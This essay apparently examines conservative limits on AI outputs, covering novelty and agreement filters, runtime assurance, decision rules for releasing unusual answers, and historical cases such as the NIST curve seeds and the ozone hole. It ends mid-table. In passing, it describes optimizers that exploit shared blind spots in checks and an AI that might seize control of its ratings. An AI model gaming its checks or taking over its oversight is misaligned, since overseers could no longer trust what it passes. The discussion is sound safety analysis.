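# Conservative limits on AI outputs and the value of correct answers humans cannot yet verify

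## What is an output envelope, and which answers can humans not yet verify?

An output envelope is the set of outputs that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may release or act on, chosen by the developer from what humans have already validated. For example, a medical system may be allowed to suggest only doses that doctors already prescribe, or a trading program to place only orders like those its human traders used to place. The limit is meant to be conservative, which means favoring options close to those already known to be acceptable. Developers use it because people have seen how familiar outputs turn out, and because much of what a faulty system produces looks odd.

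Correct answers can also look odd. A new proof, an untried molecule or an unprecedented strategy differs from what people have validated because it goes beyond what they know, so a limit on unfamiliar outputs stops it along with the mistakes. An out-of-envelope claim is any output that falls outside the envelope, whether right or wrong. Somebody has to decide what to do with it, often without being able to tell whether it is correct.

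### Range, distance and agreement

The simplest envelope is a range check, which accepts a number x only if a ≤ x ≤ b for fixed bounds a and b. A hospital pump that refuses any dose above a set maximum works this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes similar "reasonableness checks" in aircraft software, which confirm that incoming data lie in a plausible range before anything relies on them. Control engineers also clamp commands to what the hardware can carry out. The software moves an excessive value to the nearest bound, so with bounds of −1 and 1, a command of 1.7 becomes 1. Clamping is fine for a rudder but makes little sense for an answer to a question, because 1 is a different claim from 1.7 and has no evidence of its own.

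Range checks need numbers, and most of what a language model or a molecule generator produces is text or structure. A novelty filter measures distance instead. Let R be a reference set of accepted outputs and d(x, r) a measure of how much two outputs differ. The filter rejects x if even the nearest member of R is further away than a threshold τ:

reject x if min d(x, r) > τ, taking the minimum over all r in R.

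When τ is zero, the system can only repeat what R already contains, and when τ is large enough, the filter blocks nothing. In between, what the filter blocks depends on d, which measures similarity rather than correctness. A valid proof with one sign flipped is false but very close to the original, while a valid proof by a new method is far from everything in R.

An agreement filter accepts only answers that human experts would have given. A developer cannot convene a panel for every output, so in practice they would rely on recorded expert answers or on a model trained to predict them. The filter blocks any answer that no expert would have offered beforehand, even one that experts might endorse after seeing the argument for it.

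Something like an agreement filter can arise without anyone installing it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an example. Researchers asked Claude, the company's language model, to look for better attacks on AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. Claude ended its early runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher, which was also the accepted expert view. After several rounds of prompting, it found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES.

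### Four cases and two errors

An output is inside the envelope or outside it, and it is right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | Correct release | False acceptance |
| Outside the envelope | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A false rejection blocks a correct output, and a false acceptance releases a wrong one. If the default hypothesis is that the output is right, these are what statisticians call Type I and Type II errors, respectively. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same errors in a collision-avoidance system, where the default hypothesis is that no collision is imminent. A Type I error, or false alarm, is an unnecessary swerve, and a Type II error, or missed detection, is a failure to swerve when a collision is imminent.

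Moving a given boundary outward reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, and how serious each error is varies by field (designers tolerate more false alarms from lift doors than from a fighter jet). An operator can see from the filter whether an answer was released or blocked (the table's row), but can learn whether it was correct (the column) only through verification, which blocked answers seldom get. The operator may therefore have a decent estimate of false acceptances, since released errors tend to be discovered, and almost no idea of the number of false rejections.

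### Drawing the line by consequences

Novelty filters, agreement filters, and range checks with bounds based on past values all judge an output by its resemblance to something earlier. Engineers who build aircraft and robots often set limits based on what an output would lead to. In a practice they call runtime assurance, a monitor tracks an unverified controller while it operates, and a simple verified controller takes over when the system reaches a safety boundary.

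In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn of nearly 9 g above Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then predicted an impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was the pilot, but the same arrangement works around a neural network because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands.

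A system can satisfy a constraint now and still be unable to keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour satisfies the constraint of not hitting the wall, but no driver could stop it in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep satisfying the constraint indefinitely. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so at distance d from the wall it is safe only if v ≤ √(2d). At a distance of eight units, the speed limit is 4. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for when the backup controller takes over in the Simplex architecture, the classic form of runtime assurance. Engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that reflects how far the system can move in one time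 step, and the backup controller takes over once the state leaves the smaller set.

An unprecedented manoeuvre passes this test as long as the brakes can still prevent a collision with the wall, because the test doesn't compare the approach with how anyone has driven before. Humans have validated the constraint and the backup controller, and the main controller's outputs can be arbitrarily strange if they pass the test.

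Such envelopes still reject good actions, but for a different reason. Safe sets are hard to compute, and the ones engineers can certify may be much smaller than the true safe set. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, make this point about Simplex systems, where an uncertified controller may operate only within the backup controller's certified region. Their method constructs safe regions at runtime to suit the context, and switches among several backup controllers to enlarge the space in which the uncertified controller may operate.

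A larger obstacle to applying the idea to answers is that a consequence envelope needs a model of how the system behaves, a precise statement of what counts as harm and a fallback that is always available. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that even "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the context and assumptions. For a conjectured theorem or a proposed drug, there is usually no equation of motion to predict the consequences, which is probably why designers rely on resemblance instead.

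### Claims and actions

Zheng and colleagues describe the Simplex loop as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but its power to move the machine depends on conditions that the monitor keeps checking. The system may reject or alter a single action, which engineers call shielding, or hand over control entirely.

The same separation applies to an AI system that answers questions. A claim changes nothing until someone who reads it acts on it, and in the meantime people can test it, argue about it or ignore it. An action that a system carries out has immediate effects, some of them permanent. The same knowledge can be reported as a claim or used in an action. In 2026 a Claude model found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, and Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, ahead of publication in July. That report was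 a claim, whereas using the weakness to forge signatures would have been an action. Claims can still do harm, because readers act on wrong ones and anyone can use a published attack. But the case for automatically blocking unfamiliar actions is much stronger than for unfamiliar claims, and a single envelope for both ignores this difference.

### Finding, verifying and understanding

How a reader can use an unfamiliar claim depends on how hard the claim is to check. Finding an answer means producing a candidate. Verifying it means getting good evidence that it is correct, with or without understanding why. Understanding it means knowing why it is correct, well enough to say where it would stop holding.

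Anthropic's cryptography results show the difference between finding an answer, verifying it and understanding it. The AES attack applies to a version of the cipher with 7 of its 10 rounds and runs 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They had to work through the argument because they could not run the attack, which assumes that the attacker can obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of the attacker's choosing. Another attack, on 13 of the 24 rounds of a lightweight cipher named LEA, does run on an ordinary computer. The researchers can check it by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it, which takes a few hours at most. They have verified this attack and trust it more than the AES one, but they only partly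 understand it, because they do not yet know exactly how much data it needs or why some keys take longer to recover.

"Cannot yet verify" covers several situations that call for different remedies. A method of checking may exist but need more labour or computing than anyone will pay for, or no competent expert may be available. The AES attack was a mild case of both, since Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to judge it, and the company also consulted academics. Scalable oversight methods, which let an overseer supervise a system more capable than itself, are meant mainly to address these shortages of labour and expertise.

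Other answers can be checked only by running an experiment or waiting. Reading alone can't settle whether a new molecule will be safe in patients or whether a forecast for 2035 will come true, but people know what evidence they need. The hardest claims to verify are those for which there is no known method, such as claims about what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted, or whether a plan for the next two centuries is the best available. More money would not help with either, and nobody now alive could wait long enough to see how the two-century plan turned out.

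### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In one case from the history of cryptography, the answer to a puzzle fell outside expert expectation but was easy to check. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves for encryption and digital signatures. Those over prime fields have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Software derives b by hashing a "seed", which scrambles it into a string of fixed length. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and did not explain them. If the NSA knew of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried different seeds until one produced such a curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that this suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator.

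Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the seeds, said in 2014 that he had hashed a humorous English message and forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his guesses at it, including "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize for finding the message in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. He presented the problem as password cracking, where one guesses a sentence, hashes it and compares the result with the seed.

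According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude in October 2026 how the seeds were generated, without mentioning the passphrase theory. The model found the answer in under 30 minutes. Solinas's program had started an ordinary random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock, drawn 20 bytes at a time and kept the strings that gave a valid curve, so the seeds did not come from a passphrase.

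An agreement filter would have stopped this answer, since the one man in a position to know had said otherwise. A novelty filter that compared it with the phrases people had proposed would also have stopped it, because a clock reading does not resemble a joke about Bob and Jerry. Only a range check on the date would have let it through, since the times all fall in 1997 and 1998, when Solinas was at work.

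Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked it alone by rewriting the procedure as a short program and reproducing the seeds. When the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string it yields is the published seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves. Trying ten thousand strings for every second of two years covers about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates, and there are more than 10⁴⁸ strings of that length, so the odds of hitting a given seed by luck are below one in 10³⁶. The starting time is therefore a certificate, meaning evidence that accompanies an answer and that a simple, trusted procedure can check. Checking it would have been harder in 1997, when the calculations that decide whether a curve is valid were at the edge of what was possible. Off-the-shelf software now does them in minutes.

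The procedure yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published. Valsorda found no rule that accounts for the missing ones, though a bug in the original code is one possibility. The gap does not make the backdoor theory plausible, because the technique that critics had proposed needed about 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30, even if it could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates after it.

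## Why reject an answer for being unusual, and what does that cost?

The answer to the elliptic-curve puzzle was surprising, correct and easy to check. Most surprising answers are wrong, and many are hard to check, so rejecting them without checking can be a sensible policy. Its merit depends mainly on how rare correct surprising answers are and how good the available checks are.

### Why surprising results are usually wrong

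David Hume gave the classic argument in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Suppose a witness reports something that contradicts all past experience. Either it happened, or the witness is lying or mistaken. Hume advised accepting the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

Let π be the probability of an event before anyone testifies, s the chance that a witness would report it if it happened, and f the chance that the witness would report it if it did not. The report is more likely true than false only if πs > (1 − π)f. If π is one in a million, then even if the witness would make such a false report only once in a thousand occasions, the odds after the report are still about a thousand to one against the event.

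Hume also discussed a case where this reasoning leads to a false belief. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" and was right to demand very strong testimony, since the reports resembled nothing he had known. But all the prince's experience came from a warm climate, so it was poor evidence about what water does in a cold one. An output envelope has the same weakness when a system works on problems unlike those the envelope's reference set came from.

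Statisticians have a rule, called Twyman's law after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give it a chapter in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a handbook for companies that test changes to their websites. Suppose such a company finds that a new button raises revenue by 40%, when no earlier change has managed more than 2%. The logging code may have counted some purchases twice, or lost data from one of the two test groups. Faults like these are more common than real 40% improvements, so a fault is the more likely explanation.

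Twyman's law is a claim about how often surprising results are errors rather than real findings, so how strongly it applies depends on the source. A surprising result from an instrument that seldom fails is more credible than the same result from one that fails weekly.

### The optimizer's curse

An AI system often produces many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes errors more likely among the answers people see. Even if each score is right on average, the winning score tends to be too high, because an overrated answer is more likely to win. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

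If three options are all worth zero and each one's score includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options and 3.24 with a thousand, although every option is still worth zero.

Now suppose the options do differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the scores is 1 + 4 = 5. Quality contributes one fifth of that, so an option's expected quality is a fifth of its score. The highest-scoring of a thousand options has an average score of about 7.2, of which about 1.4 is quality and 5.8 is error.

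Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score toward what one would have expected beforehand, and to shrink it more when the score is less reliable. This justifies some conservatism, because scores for unfamiliar options are usually less reliable when the scorer has seen few similar cases. If the error for an unfamiliar option has a standard deviation of 4, the option's expected quality is only a seventeenth of its score, or about 0.4 for a score of 7.2. If the error for a familiar option has a standard deviation of 1, its expected quality is half its score, so a familiar option that scores only 2 has an expected quality of 1.0 and is the better choice.

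The search can still be useful. In the example where every option had the same error, the winner was 1.4 standard deviations better than an average option. A filter that rejects the winner for looking too good loses this gain.

### The release rule

Someone who must decide whether to release an unusual answer can compare the two possible outcomes. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, V the value of releasing a right answer and L the loss from releasing a wrong one. Withholding the answer is worth zero. Releasing it is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

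p > L/(L + V).

If V and L are equal, the answer only has to be more likely right than wrong. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as the right dose does good, the threshold is 99%. If a wrong research lead wastes a day and a right one saves a hundred days, the threshold is 1/101, so a chemist should welcome leads that are right 1% of the time.

An answer's unusualness matters here only as evidence about p. A novelty filter with a single threshold ignores V and L, so it treats the research lead and the drug dose alike. Unfamiliar actions need a higher p to be accepted than unfamiliar claims do, because L is usually much larger for an action.

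C. K. Chow derived an equivalent rule while working on machines that read printed characters, and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine had a "reject option", meaning that it could decline to name a character. The best policy is to name the most probable character if its probability is at least 1 − t, and to decline otherwise, where

t = (cost of declining − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

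If the loss is 0 for declining, −V for a correct reading and L for an error, then t = V/(L + V), and the machine should answer when the probability that its reading is correct is at least L/(L + V). Chow showed that no other policy makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

When a character reader rejects a character, a clerk can read it instead, so the rejection adds only a little labour. People can't fill in this way for answers beyond human knowledge, such as a proof that nobody else has found. Rejecting a correct answer of this kind loses its full value, V, unless somebody checks it.

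Chow's result also assumes that the machine has accurate probabilities. A character reader trained only on digits may be confident that the letter S is a 5. Dubuisson and Masson, in *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes* (1993), therefore added a "distance reject" for patterns far from every known class. This rule is close to a novelty filter, and it shows that such filters are most useful far from a system's past data, where its estimate of p may be worthless and distance may be the only warning available.

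### When checking beats rejecting

An operator can also check every unusual answer and release only those that pass. Let π now be the share of unusual answers that are right, s the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass. If each check costs c, then checking is better than rejecting everything when

πsV − (1 − π)fL > c.

Suppose only 1% of unusual answers are right, and the check passes 95% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, this is what remains:

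| | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Chance that a remaining answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| After two independent checks | 90 | 1 | 99% |

About half of the answers that pass this check are wrong, even though its pass rates sound excellent. If V and L are equal, 95V − 99L is negative, so an operator who relies on the check alone would do slightly better to reject everything, even if the check were free.

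With the second check, however, the operator gains about 89V from the 10,000 answers, before checking costs, and has to run that check on only the 194 that passed the first. If both checks cost the same, the operator comes out ahead as long as each costs less than about 0.9% of V. Nearly all the expense is in the first check, so the cheaper one should come first.

Each pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f, which is 95 here. The odds start at 1 to 99, then rise to 95 to 99 after one pass and about 91 to 1 after two. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer requires 99% confidence. Two passes fall just short of that, and a third raises confidence to about 99.99%. However, each added check also rejects more right answers, and three checks together reject 14% of them.

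The odds multiply like this only if the checks fail independently. Suppose that 10 of the 9,900 wrong answers always pass because both checks share a blind spot, such as an error in a database that both use. The first check still passes about 1% of wrong answers, so its measured error rate doesn't reveal the problem. After two checks, though, about 11 wrong answers remain instead of 1, and the confidence is 89% rather than 99%. Further checks with the same blind spot never raise it above 90%, because they reject some of the right answers but none of those 10 wrong ones. If the second check just repeats the first, the confidence stays at 49%.

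A shared flaw is much more dangerous when a system searches for answers that pass. An operator measures f on ordinary wrong answers, but a system rewarded for passing will tend to find the flaw. If 1,000 of the 9,900 wrong answers exploit it rather than 10, the confidence after two checks falls to about 8%. This is the optimizer's curse again, with a pass mark in place of a score. A second check that uses a different method is therefore more useful than many repetitions of the first.

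### The Antarctic ozone readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, and people wondered why NASA had not reported the fall first. According to the popular story, its software had discarded the low readings as errors. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard that robust statistical methods, which are designed to resist outliers, were to blame, and he tried to find out whether this was true.

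*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team. The software had flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a 1.8 mm layer of pure ozone) as possible errors but kept them. The main instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad because of encoding or transmission errors. Before 1983 nobody had reported a reliable value that low. McPeters traced the myth that the software had discarded the low readings to a television interview with a colleague who was not directly involved in the data processing and had answered incorrectly.

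*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the limit also had a technical basis. The satellite measured ultraviolet light, and the software converted it into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 units. The conversion was unreliable far outside that range, so a flagged value was both unusual and beyond what the method could reliably measure. The team later worked around this by extrapolating from the profiles for 200 and 250 units, and the resulting maps proved roughly right.

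Data processing ran about nine months late, so the readings for October 1983 arrived in mid-1984, and the number of flags jumped. The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life, but ruled that out. It then compared the readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths. New readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference the following August, and the British paper appeared between those dates.

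Most of this account comes from NASA's own staff, who had a reputation to defend. In an oral history that a reader quotes beneath a blog post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, Farman said that NASA was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at it, though he granted that NASA had not deleted the readings. Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, calls the popular story "mostly true, but not quite", and blames the delay on poor communication among researchers rather than on overconfidence in algorithms. The conference summary is the best evidence on the disputed question of whether NASA noticed the low values before the British paper came out, since the team could hardly have submitted it in December 1984 without having noticed them.

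Communication had been poor. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to ask whether satellite data could confirm ozone values of around 200 units at Halley Bay. Bhartia and McPeters found that the letter went to an ozone scientist there who did not work with the satellites, and no record shows that he contacted the satellite team. Even if he had, that team had not yet processed the data.

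The range check worked tolerably well as a quick first screen. The serious mistake came from the second check, where a faulty ground station made correct readings look wrong for several months. NASA limited the damage by keeping the flagged readings, so the team could reprocess them, and by counting the flags. A single reading of 170 units is probably a glitch, but transmission glitches should be scattered across the globe and the year, so thousands of such readings in one place and one season need another explanation.

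### Storms that contradict the forecast

Weather services decide several times a day which surprising measurements to believe. Each new forecast starts from a blend of fresh observations and a short-range forecast made some hours earlier, known as the background. Before blending them, the software rejects any observation y that is too far from the background value b:

reject y if |y − b| > k√(σₒ² + σ_b²),

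where σₒ and σ_b are the typical errors of the observation and the background, and k is a constant that the service picks. Suppose the background puts the air pressure at a ship's position at 985 hectopascals, the combined typical error is 2, and k is 5. The software then rejects any report that differs by more than 10, including one of 972.

The rejection is usually right, because somebody has mistyped a digit or the ship's recorded position is wrong. But an accurate barometer would also read 972 if a storm were deepening faster than forecast. The check uses the forecast to screen out evidence that the forecast is wrong, so its false rejections tend to come in the storms that the forecast has missed. Correct observations are most valuable in those storms, and an average error rate over all observations does not show this.

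The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used to treat outliers as gross errors unrelated to the weather, and gave them virtually no weight. In *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control in the ECMWF 4D-Var* (2015), Tavolato and Isaksen found that this assumption was poor for almost every observing system in use. Under their replacement, an observation keeps its full weight up to a cutoff distance from the background. Beyond the cutoff, its weight declines in inverse proportion to the distance, so an observation four times as far away as the cutoff keeps a quarter of its weight.

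This made it safe for the centre to relax its rejection limits. In case studies, the new method made better use of observations, especially in intense cyclones. One faulty barometer can do little harm at a quarter of its normal weight, but several ships that agree on a deep low can still shift the starting point of the forecast. Partial weighting works here because a forecast combines many numbers, whereas a diagnosis has to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

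### What an agreement filter would cost in diagnosis

The ozone and weather cases show that false rejections happen, but not how often. Researchers can roughly estimate the rate in medical diagnosis by testing an AI system on old cases whose answers they already know. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them.

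The test imitates a consultation. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built it from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as they describe in the study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings, and a second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

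A hypothetical agreement filter releases the system's diagnosis only if a physician, working alone, reaches the same one. The physician is right in 36% of cases and the system in 83%, so the filter blocks a correct diagnosis in at least 83 − 36 = 47% of all cases, more than half of the system's correct answers. The figure is this low only if the system solves every case that the physician solves. If their successes were statistically independent, it would be 0.83 × 0.64, or about 53% of cases, and it could be as high as 64%.

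In return, the filter blocks most of the system's wrong diagnoses, which make up 17% of cases. Even if it blocked all of them and as few right ones as possible, it would be better than releasing everything only if 0.17L > 0.47V, meaning a wrong diagnosis does at least 2.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may well be true of a diagnosis that leads straight to chemotherapy, but it probably isn't true of a suggestion to the doctor about which test to order next.

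The two scores in the preprint are not directly comparable, because Nori and colleagues scored the AI systems on all 304 cases but the physicians on only the 56 most recent, which the developers had held back for testing. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so if the published study used the same design, the gap on the same cases would probably be somewhat larger than 47 points. The physicians' score is also an average over individuals (in the preprint, 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses), so the estimate applies to a filter that consults one physician at random. A filter that accepted a match with any of several physicians would block fewer correct answers.

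The choice of physicians matters even more. Those in the preprint were all generalists, 17 from primary care and 4 from hospitals, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Every case had a published diagnosis, so these answers were within human knowledge, and a panel of the right specialists would have agreed with many of them. But an agreement filter blocks an answer that no expert would have given, whoever sits on the panel.

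The loss is smaller on easier cases. In a set of more typical emergency cases, EconoTimes reports accuracy of 80% for the system and 47% for physicians, so the loss is at least 33% of cases. In a separate study by Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, April 2026), as summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. If both faced the same cases, the minimum loss there would be only 12% to 17%.

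The filter would also do better in real clinics than on the hard cases. None of the patients in the 304 cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that was not there. A rare diagnosis is far less likely to be right among ordinary patients than among cases that a journal chose for their difficulty. This lowers p in the release rule and strengthens the case for rejecting or checking an unusual diagnosis.

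Checking an unusual answer can be cheap, however. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, OpenAI's o3 model focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, running on the same model, considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a laboratory test for toxic alcohols confirmed it. The whole workup cost $795.

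## How do conservative AI designs treat plans without precedent?

A filter acts on an answer after a system produces it. Designers can also build conservatism into the system itself, through the concepts it learns, the way it chooses plans or the rewards it trains on. An unprecedented plan then never reaches a filter, because the system doesn't generate it or doesn't choose it. This saves the labour of checking, but it also leaves no record of the plan. If an agent never proposes a cure, people can't go back and review it the way NASA could reprocess the low ozone readings that its software had kept and counted.

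### Narrow concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, begins with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers:

| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
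| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learning system that looks for the simplest rule will settle on "all odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, though neither looks much like the examples. A rule that accepts only the listed examples accepts nothing new, like a novelty filter with a threshold of zero. A conservative concept is a compromise between the two, a rule that is still simple but accepts as few things as possible. The odd numbers from 3 to 19 would qualify, as would the primes, a slightly more complicated but narrower rule.

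A conservative learner wrongly rejects 21 if the person was thinking of all odd numbers, while the simplest rule wrongly accepts it if the person was thinking of primes. The seven answers are consistent with both. Arbital argues for narrowness because designers may not know where their examples are ambiguous in this way, so a system that guesses broadly may be guessing about something important.

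In the burrito problem, a powerful AI system has to make a burrito that people can safely eat, after seeing five burritos and five other objects. If none of the ten contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude a burrito that does. The designers could add such a burrito as a negative example, but the system might then allow ricin, and after that a radioactive isotope of iodine. With a narrow concept of a burrito, the designers don't need to think of every poison, because none of the five good burritos contains any. The concept still has to be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five. It also has to describe burritos rather than pictures of burritos, since a poisoned one can look the same as a safe one.

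A large penalty for false positives would not make a classifier reject the poison. One reader suggested on the page that the approach is just a simple classifier with such a penalty, perhaps 100 times the penalty for false negatives. If good and bad cases are equally common, that is the release rule with L = 100V, so the classifier should accept only what is at least 99% likely to be right. But a rule that allows botulinum makes no mistakes on ten examples that contain none, so the penalty never applies to it. The preference for narrow rules has to come from somewhere other than the examples.

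The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that designers should work on conservative concepts. He felt hopeless about getting a system to generalize "burrito" correctly from samples. He argued that if people can instead run a judge on actual burritos, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will earn high rewards by sticking to it, so nobody has to engineer the caution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended work on conservative concepts, asked what would stop the system from seizing control of the ratings or using a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the judge could be stronger than the system making the burritos. If the judge examines only 1% of burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the system used to make it, and still use only half as many in total.

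The two proposals treat unfamiliar answers very differently. A judge can test a strange burrito and approve it, while a boundary drawn around past burritos excludes it untested. The boundary mostly causes false rejections if a good judge exists, but it may be the only protection available if there isn't one.

### Conservative plans and flagged steps

A system can also be conservative about how it achieves a goal. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble it. In another of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players run around in a game and then has to design a character that moves a box across a room. It could let the character fly, but it keeps it on the ground, like the players it watched.

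A third example shows how conservatism limits discovery. A conservative planner whose goal is to produce smiles might give people existing drugs, such as heroin, but would not invent new ones. It would therefore never find a better antidepressant, and the familiar method it uses instead is terrible. Arbital says this result would still be closer to what people wanted than a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, which a system with a broad concept of smiling might produce, but doesn't claim that conservatism solves the problem.

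A softer version flags unusual plans for the user instead of rejecting them automatically. If synthesizing the burrito had fewer side effects than any other method, the system could mark the synthesis as a non-conservative step and show it to the user before doing anything. The user can easily see that nanomachines are unusual but may have no idea whether they are safe. Arbital concedes that flagging inherits the usual problems of relying on users. Flagging can also miss a plan whose steps are all ordinary but whose combination is not, such as a dozen routine purchases that together supply the ingredients for a poison.

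The main risk Arbital describes is loopholes. If a powerful system searches all the options classed as conservative for the one that scores highest on some other measure, it may find the one dangerous option that the definition let in. In the number game, suppose the right concept is "primes from 3 to 19" but the system has learned "odd numbers from 3 to 19". Seven of the nine numbers it accepts are prime, so a random pick would usually be fine (quantilizers, agents that sample from the good options instead of taking the best, are based on this idea). But if someone asks for the accepted number with the most divisors, the system returns 15, which is not prime.

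A stricter definition might treat an option as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the property the search was looking for. This would cover 15, the only number in the range with four divisors, but also most discoveries, since the best molecule in a large search is usually exceptional in this way. Arbital notes the further difficulty that anything the system plans is special in at least one respect, because the system planned it.

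### The pessimistic agent

Arbital describes what a designer might want, without an algorithm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a cautious agent mathematically and prove what it will do. The agent acts in steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers many world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions. Each model has a weight, the agent's probability that the model is true, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At every step the agent does the following:

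1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction β.
2. It works out how much reward each possible policy would earn in each of these models, counting later rewards for less, and notes the policy's worst result.
3. It picks the policy whose worst result is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do there. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

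If M is the set of models the agent keeps and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in model ν, the agent's own choice is the π that maximizes the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in M.

Suppose a medical agent has three models and two drugs:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
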